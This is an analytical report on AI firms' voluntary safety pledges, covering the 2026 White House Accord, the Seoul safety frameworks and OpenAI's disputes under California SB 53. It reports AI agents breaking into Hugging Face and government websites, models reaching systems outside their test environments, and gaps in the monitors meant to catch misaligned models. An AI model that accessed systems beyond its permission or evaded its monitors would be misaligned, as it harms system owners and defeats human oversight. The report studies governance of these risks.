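AI systems had already caused incidents when the White House asked for pledges again in 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

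On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch that day, but Microsoft did not sign the accord.

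The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of "controls and audits". CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for parts of these layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
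| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from staff and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The 2023 commitments mainly listed actions for the companies to take, without specifying who should check compliance. The 2026 Accord mainly lists who should do that checking, and it applies to models during training as well as after release.

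But the Accord does not require companies to publish the audit reports, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. In 2023, by contrast, the companies promised public reports on their models, and these gave Wang and colleagues some of their evidence.

The Accord also has no legal force, and it creates no penalties, government certificate or supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that breaks its promise risks criticism, and perhaps a stricter law later, but it loses nothing the White House has granted it. The task force can ask about progress, as it did in December, which is more than the 2023 pledges provided for.

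### Who audits, and what the auditor may see

The companies choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. The White House's December statement refers to companies hiring the auditors, and the Accord gives the government no role in selecting or approving them. Financial auditors work on similar terms, and researchers have tested in other industries whether being paid by the audited company affects what auditors report. However, financial audits also follow detailed rules on who may act as auditor and what counts as independence, and the Accord has no such rules.

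It does not define what the auditor must test or how. Its clause on outside assessment does not guarantee any particular access to models, staff or records. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may fill some of these gaps, but they would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes how an audit could satisfy the Accord but reveal very little. A developer hires a firm, agrees on a narrow scope and gets a favourable report. Major risks may lie outside the scope, and the firm may have helped to design the controls it is judging. Another developer could meet the same commitment with a far more demanding assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes follows from the Accord's text. She wants assessors to disclose their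 commercial ties and methods, and to state in their reports what they left out.

An auditor with full access may still change nothing. Mondaq notes that the Accord does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If an auditor reports in the week before a launch that a model can evade its monitoring, the committee might delay the launch or accept management's assurance that engineers will fix the fault afterwards. Either response could count as making sure the company deals with the problem.

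The December dates make some of this easier to check. For example, journalists can ask whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, and which one. But if the companies use all the time they have, they will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The board committees could then review compliance on the day the standards take effect, before anyone has tested the controls against them. Such a review could confirm that a company has a team, an auditor and written standards, which are the formal parts an organisation can most easily adopt for display.

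Some of these parts are not new. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. Such a company can meet the December deadline by giving its existing team a new title, without changing its conduct. Hiring an auditor is a better test of whether conduct has changed, at least for a company that has never had one examine its safety controls.

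### Evaluators inside the company

Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already made a promise that could go further. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged that his company would match the commitment.

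An embedded evaluator works inside the company. While a visiting auditor sees the documents that staff prepare and the models they present, someone who is there every week can notice that a test was dropped, or that engineers switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. The ILO's staff in Doha learned of employers' evasions in a similar way.

Whether an evaluator learns this much depends on the terms. A company could give an outsider a desk but no access to its most capable unreleased model, or bar the evaluator from publishing anything without the company's approval. It could also choose the evaluator and end the arrangement at will. So the pledge can be checked only when a company names its evaluators and publishes what they may see, whom they may tell and who can remove them.

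The White House did not adopt the idea of embedding evaluators. The Accord, signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, calls for an external auditor or evaluator but does not require anyone to work inside the company, and none of the December dates reported by CNA is for this. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore meet the full White House timetable by hiring an ordinary auditor, without keeping their September promise.

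### Useful norms or a substitute for law

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that they let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment while the technology is changing, so that legislators can later require what worked. Mondaq's analysis of the Accord suggests that it may matter more as a model for regulation than as regulation. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the Accord includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time, and the companies undertake to carry out the steps whether or not anyone requires them.

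The 2023 pledges have had some influence of this kind. They gave researchers a text to measure companies against, which Wang and colleagues needed to write their 30 indicators. Companies made another set of voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In June 2026 OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* listed the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a national safety framework. Anthropic publishes a page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to the actions it has taken, a practice that Wang and colleagues recommend to other companies.

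The Accord seems to contain few new ideas. Crowell & Moring finds similar provisions in state laws and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes independent third-party evaluation. Illinois requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. The Illinois law was already part of the debate in Washington in June, so the White House was following the states on audits.

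Critics fear that pledges displace law, because a government that has obtained a promise can say it has acted. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the Accord as an instruction to press ahead, show optimism and "police yourselves". When the companies signed, members of both parties had drafted bills on AI. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had said the meeting would be an utter failure unless it led to real guardrails. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

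Companies can also use a voluntary measure to argue against binding rules elsewhere. In June 2026 Trump signed an order suggesting that companies let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that barely a day later the industry was pressing Congress harder to deal with the patchwork of state and local AI laws, and that companies hoped the order would strengthen their case. If Congress replaced state laws with something weaker, the order would have helped to reduce the companies' legal duties. OpenAI's proposal at the time, by contrast, built on state laws and included mandatory review of models.

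The record doesn't establish that the pledges displaced regulation, though the argument is plausible. Congress had been reluctant to regulate technology companies long before 2023, as AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) points out, so the lack of a federal law is poor evidence that the pledges prevented one. After obtaining its pledges, the Biden administration still issued an executive order with mandatory requirements later in 2023. Several states have also passed laws while the pledges were in place. The White House's attitude has changed, however. In 2023 the companies promised to act until regulation arrived, whereas the Accord treats regulation as something that may one day make sense.

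The parties' positions in September 2026 were also unusual. FIFA and WADA demanded more than the Iranian and Russian authorities wanted to give, whereas Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI were publicly calling for more government oversight while Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". This suggests that the president wanted promises in place of rules at least as much as the companies did. But a company risks little by calling for regulation when the law is unlikely to pass, and by June the prospects for any AI bill that year were already poor. The companies' lobbying on the detailed provisions of the FRONTIER Act would be better evidence of what they are willing to accept.

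## The safety frameworks AI companies promised in Seoul

The White House pledges of 2023 did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer held it back. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had promised to define that threshold in writing. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

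### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, is more specific than the 2023 commitments. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It had to explain how it chose the thresholds and make them precise enough for someone to assess whether a model had crossed one. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep risk below them, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. If no safeguard could do that, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", with no exception for a company whose competitors continue.

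The companies also promised to follow their frameworks, to be open about how they did so, and to explain what part outsiders played in checking. They repeated all eight White House commitments in slightly different words. Nine of the 16 companies had already made those commitments in 2023.

One clause allowed the companies to change their "approaches" because the science was still developing, and said they would publish updates that gave their reasons. The text contains no penalty and no arrangement for inspection.

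### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20 signatories. The dates in this table come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected the public versions of every framework.

| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul promise | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (17 May 2024) |
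| Between the promise and the Paris summit | Naver (June 2024), Magic (July 2024), Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February) |
| During the Paris summit | xAI (10 February, a draft), Cohere (11 February) |
| After the deadline | Nvidia (17 February 2025) |
| None by September 2026 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

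Of the original 16 signatories, eight had published frameworks when the Paris summit opened and ten when it closed, if xAI's draft counts. xAI replaced the draft with a final version in August 2025, six months late. Of all 20 signatories, 11 had published by the end of the summit and 12 a week later. The research organisation METR still counted 12 in December 2025, and Zhu's collection of September 2026 also contained 12.

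Of the other eight, IBM instead published a summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework as of 3 June 2026. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the Index's grading penalised open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised. Meta was also releasing open models in early 2025, and it published a framework a week before the deadline.

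Six companies published their first framework within nine days in February 2025, after having almost nine months to do so, which is good evidence that the deadline changed what they did. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written in Paris during the summit, Wildeford saw the burst of publications as a sign that the industry took its commitments seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them.

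Some companies published frameworks that left out parts of what they had promised in Seoul. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most signatories had not delivered every component, and named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) allows a rough check on the central promise. Nine of the 12 frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So 19 months after Seoul, six of the 20 signatories had published frameworks covering the whole promise to stop, and several of the six have since weakened it.

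### What the texts commit companies to

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded the same 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will apply, and who makes and checks the decisions.

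Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one company has already accepted each of these practices in writing, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best practices reached 75. For example, the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

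The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against a risk management model that three of them had helped to write, and they acknowledge that a young field may naturally score badly against industries with decades of practice. Still, some of the gaps are basic. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure.

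These scores measure what a company has committed to in writing, not whether it keeps those commitments. A company with a thin framework may run excellent tests that it never mentions, and one with a detailed framework may skip the tests it describes without losing points. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of action when they scored the White House pledges, but SaferAI's study doesn't assess action, so it can't show whether a company's compliance is performative or substantive.

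But the wording limits how well anyone could later check compliance. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. A company that commits to considering a pause can comply by discussing one, even if it never pauses. Several companies also measured the risk from their models relative to what competitors had released, so if a competitor lowers its standards, they can lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

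### Changes the companies did not announce

A company that isn't following its framework can also rewrite the framework to match its conduct. The Seoul commitments allow revisions but require companies to explain them publicly. Zhu tested how well they do so by comparing successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, one commitment at a time, across 12 revisions.

Zhu counted a change if it altered how a commitment binds the company, for instance its scope, its threshold, or whether the company "will" or "may" do something. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post, would learn of the change. xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The other eight revisions contained 392 changes.

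| What the company's account revealed | Example | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | Meta's log recorded that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | 140 (36%) |
| Only the general area | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, and its log mentioned "adjusting" the schedule | 134 (34%) |
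| Nothing | Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | 118 (30%) |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64 per cent of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. If "silent" covers only changes a company did not mention at all, the figure is 30 per cent.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, 75 per cent loosened a commitment by weakening it, removing it or moving it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48 per cent. Neither figure reflects how important each commitment was. For example, Meta's revision of April 2026 added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and loosened 11, but one of those 11 was the rule against releasing high-risk models.

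Companies were less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. They failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The difference comes almost entirely from partial announcements, since companies left out about the same share of both altogether (33 and 30 per cent). Typically, a company names the subject it has revised but doesn't say that the new rule is looser. For example, Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced a revision that removed a numerical anchor, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of them.

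Zhu considers two explanations. In a large organisation, the people who write the change log may not know about every edit, but that alone would not make them miss weakenings more often than other changes. Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan described it, would produce that pattern, because an organisation that keeps up a formal structure for outsiders advertises what it adds and says less about what it relaxes. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that the people who write change logs may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

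The numbers are less reliable than they look. Zhu used Anthropic's model Claude for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a change was fully or partly announced. Re-examining disputed cases cut the narrower figure from 53 per cent to about 30 but barely changed the headline figure. The individual examples are more reliable, because Zhu published both versions of each passage and anyone can compare them.

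By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file with one that had a narrower scope but the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the replacement covered only those that exceeded them. The White House pledges of July 2023 had a similar limit.

The best remedy Zhu found was a redline, a copy that marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which removed its promise to pause.

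### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in September 2023 to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Zhu found that the next major version, in October 2024, softened this commitment. If Anthropic could not apply the required safeguards at once, it would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve simpler interim measures. The change log did not mention this change.

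In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic still firmly promised to pause training if a model proved as capable as one that required a certain level of security. Training would stay paused until that security was in place. In some circumstances, Anthropic would even delete a model's weights.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed both commitments. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release as needed, but only while it has a significant lead. For the promise to apply, Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a highly capable model, and there must be "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too. Competitors do not usually publish their training plans, so this condition is hard to meet. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it still has a lead.

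Anthropic explained in an announcement that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels of danger, and that it wanted commitments that were difficult but "still achievable in the current environment". It believed other risks needed action by the whole industry, so the new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone. A year earlier, Wildeford had described the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma. All companies would be better off if all were careful, but one that slows down alone loses customers and influence to those that don't. On this view, if Anthropic paused alone, it might hand the lead to less careful developers without making the world safer.

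For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it.

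Their main objection was that conditions of this kind reinforce one another. If every company promised to stop only while it was clearly ahead, at most one would have to stop at any time. In a close race no company is clearly ahead, so all of them could keep the promise without any ever having to stop. The promise would therefore fail when companies feel the most pressure to cut corners. In mid-2026, according to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms all could verify. Neither defined what would trigger or end such a pause.

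If the company with the strictest policy loosens its rules, other companies may also find it easier to argue in court that their own looser rules amount to reasonable care. Wildeford points out that judges who decide whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do.

Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The Index also relies largely on what companies publish and assumes their official reports are truthful. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, so the two sets of grades are not independent. But the Index's finding about the pause does not depend on the grades. The old and new wording of Anthropic's policy supports the finding for Anthropic, and Meta's change log supports it for Meta.

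It is less clear whether version 3.0 breaks the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exemption for companies that are behind. However, the text describes all its detailed paragraphs, including that one, as approaches that may evolve if the company explains why, and Anthropic did explain. On that reading, a signatory can drop almost any commitment if it does so publicly, which would leave very little of what the governments announced in 2024.

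### Whether an announced weakening is performative

Performative compliance requires a display of conformity, so a company that openly drops a promise is not performatively complying with it. Anthropic could have left the pledge in place and later ignored it or reinterpreted it to avoid what it required. By changing the text, it gave competitors, governments and its own staff a more accurate idea of what it would do. Companies will have a reason to abandon promises quietly if critics treat doing so openly as worse.

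That defence covers the pause but not the whole revision. Of the 86 changes Zhu counted in version 3.0, 56 loosened a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic's account of the changes ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of them and left out 27. One omitted change concerned the old policy's expectation of independent security checks, such as testing by well-known outside experts. Anthropic moved those provisions, in vaguer form, to a separate compliance document without telling readers of the announcement where they had gone.

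The timing further complicates the defence. The cost of real change (C in the model at the start of this report) was small as long as no AI model forced Anthropic to choose between stopping and breaking its word. The reward began in 2023, when the pledge helped to establish Anthropic as the cautious company. By its own account, Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels at which the pledge would have been hardest to keep, so nobody can now know whether it would have paused. An organisation that openly refuses a commitment usually forgoes the reward, but Anthropic still came first in the AI Safety Index five months later, with a grade of C+.

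Anthropic came first in the Index partly because it had kept or added an officer responsible for the policy, outside reviews of its risk reports, and third-party checks on whether it follows its own procedures. Under version 3.0, it is supposed to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic has therefore promised less about stopping and more about letting others see what it does. If the outside reviewers get real access, the new policy could be easier to verify than the old one, even though it demands less.

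In August 2026, six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic stopped some of its work. It reported in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model practises during training. A company that pauses loses time and computing capacity, so a pause is better evidence of willingness to stop than a written policy. It also shows that a company can still pause after dropping its promise to do so.

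The August pause was a much smaller step than the old pledge might have required. The pledge fixed in advance a point at which Anthropic would have to stop, even if stopping meant losing its lead. In August, Anthropic paused some kinds of training rather than all work on a dangerous model, and it chose the scope and length itself. It had also disclosed that summer that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so it had commercial and legal reasons to slow down whatever its policy required. To judge whether the pause was comparable to what the pledge required, an outsider would need to know which training runs Anthropic interrupted and how much the interruptions delayed its next model.

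## OpenAI's safety framework under California law

A company that broke the commitments made in Seoul by ignoring its own safety framework faced no penalty and risked little more than criticism. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. The largest AI developers must now publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no misleading statements about their compliance. Under the law, an incident is catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, depending on its severity.

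California lets developers choose what their safety frameworks promise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed the state's own safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. SB 53 followed a year later, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, thinks SB 53 demands very little. He says a company adopts "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and may change it, but may not break it or lie about it.

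### The incentive to write less

A law that requires few specific promises but punishes developers for breaking the ones they make turns each such promise into a legal risk. Suppose two developers run the same tests equally carefully, work through their lists of promised steps once a year, and miss one step in 20. The first developer's framework lists 100 steps that an outsider could check, so it can expect five violations a year and fines of up to $5 million. The second lists ten steps and can expect one violation every two years. The first developer is ten times as exposed because it told the public more about the same tests.

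Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this pattern. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. This was separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which it later revised to drop its promise to pause. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. Gallagher draws on The Midas Project's own tracking of AI companies, so hers is the accusers' account. Anthropic kept publishing its fuller policy, so readers lost no information, but the law did not cover the detailed promises in it.

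The fines alone may not explain such caution. Gallagher points out that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion when she wrote, more than 700,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. A company's lawyers may worry more about having to hand over internal records in an investigation, or about a finding that the company lied.

Binding rules can also affect how staff judge a model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that they had those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He was describing a voluntary policy, and a legal penalty for lacking safeguards would presumably add to the pressure.

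Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes defending the law's approach, thinks its lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a company has kept its commitments, a question that arose within six weeks of the law taking effect.

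### Whether a "High" rating was enough

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI was not certain the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, so it applied the rating as a precaution. In one test, which used simulated networks, the model broke through in 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor.

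A High rating triggers several safeguards. Some protect against misuse by customers, and OpenAI described these at length. Others protect against misalignment, in which the model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. When OpenAI's own staff used GPT-5.3-Codex, a system reviewed the model's activity afterward, but OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal use.

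Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It had already defended itself in a note in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any High cyber rating required these safeguards. It wrote that it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

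Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other writers on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI lends their view some support by conceding in its note that a reader could interpret the text as The Midas Project did.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that substitute tests had found no such ability and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it admitted in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for autonomy. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

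Other findings in the system card are mixed. An American government testing centre saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security firm Irregular, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that it had little tendency towards misalignment.

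OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. But it did not apply the misalignment safeguards, because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker than its cyber tests. If it had used the same standard for autonomy as for cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law or shows what the framework's drafters originally meant. Drafts or emails from before the release could show whether anyone at OpenAI had adopted the narrower reading before it became useful. The published record shows only that OpenAI announced its reading in the same document that introduced the model. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract. No independent body settles such questions before a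 release, so in practice OpenAI decided the meaning of an ambiguous sentence that bound it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Other companies have done the same. xAI's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google released a much-improved version of its Deep Think system without publishing a new risk evaluation. Google replied that the system ran on an older model whose evaluation still applied, and that more tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. When Google released a new model a week later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on it.

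### Whether internal models were already "Critical"

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts argued that the models behind them had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, passed its own red lines, a model can meet the cyber definition in either of two ways:

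- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for a Critical model.

Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model involved had met the definition. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported Calvin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI should explain to the public much more fully how the threshold worked.

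OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

The incident is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the company and its defences were real. But breaching one company doesn't show that a model can defeat many well-defended systems, which the first route to Critical requires. Johnston himself pointed out that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in July might not have been severe enough. The second route fits better, since nobody had told the models to attack the company. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether their strategy was new and whether the target was defended well enough.

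The incident also weakened OpenAI's February defence. Johnston argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, because they had reportedly operated on their own for days, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had a High cyber rating, so it seemed to meet both of OpenAI's conditions for those safeguards. The break-out does not prove that OpenAI had no safeguards, because safeguards can fail. Establishing whether they were missing or had failed would require internal records of what OpenAI had installed and when.

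On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. It named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and began releasing the model two days later. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. By that standard, the halt clause applied to Astra from 7 August at the latest, unless OpenAI had already specified suitable safeguards. The clause as Nolan quotes it depends on what OpenAI has "specified", so the company can end a halt by approving standards it writes itself.

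### The risk tiers nobody has seen

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Under it, OpenAI assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model gets a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

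Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its major releases since then, which were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53 at least three times. The maximum fine is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if every missing tier counts.

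OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices match particular regulations.

This accusation is easier to check than the other two, because anyone can look for the tiers in the published safety reports. But their absence does not rule out that staff assigned tiers internally, so the case depends on whether the framework commits OpenAI to publishing its assessments or only to making them. OpenAI's reply is also more convincing for some categories than for others. Readers can learn a good deal about cyber offence from Astra's Critical rating, even without a tier. But The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control. If that is right, the older framework cannot substitute for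 the newer one on the danger that the July incident made prominent.

OpenAI's two documents also make it harder to tell which promises the law enforces. In February Nolan called the Preparedness Framework's commitments legally binding under SB 53. In July, after the second document appeared, she called the same framework voluntary. If only the newer document has legal force, the promise to halt at the Critical level may lie outside SB 53, as Anthropic's more detailed policy does. OpenAI's description of the older framework as its foundation could count against that reading, but the company has an obvious interest in choosing whichever reading suits it in each case.

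### The lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the July incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena late that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

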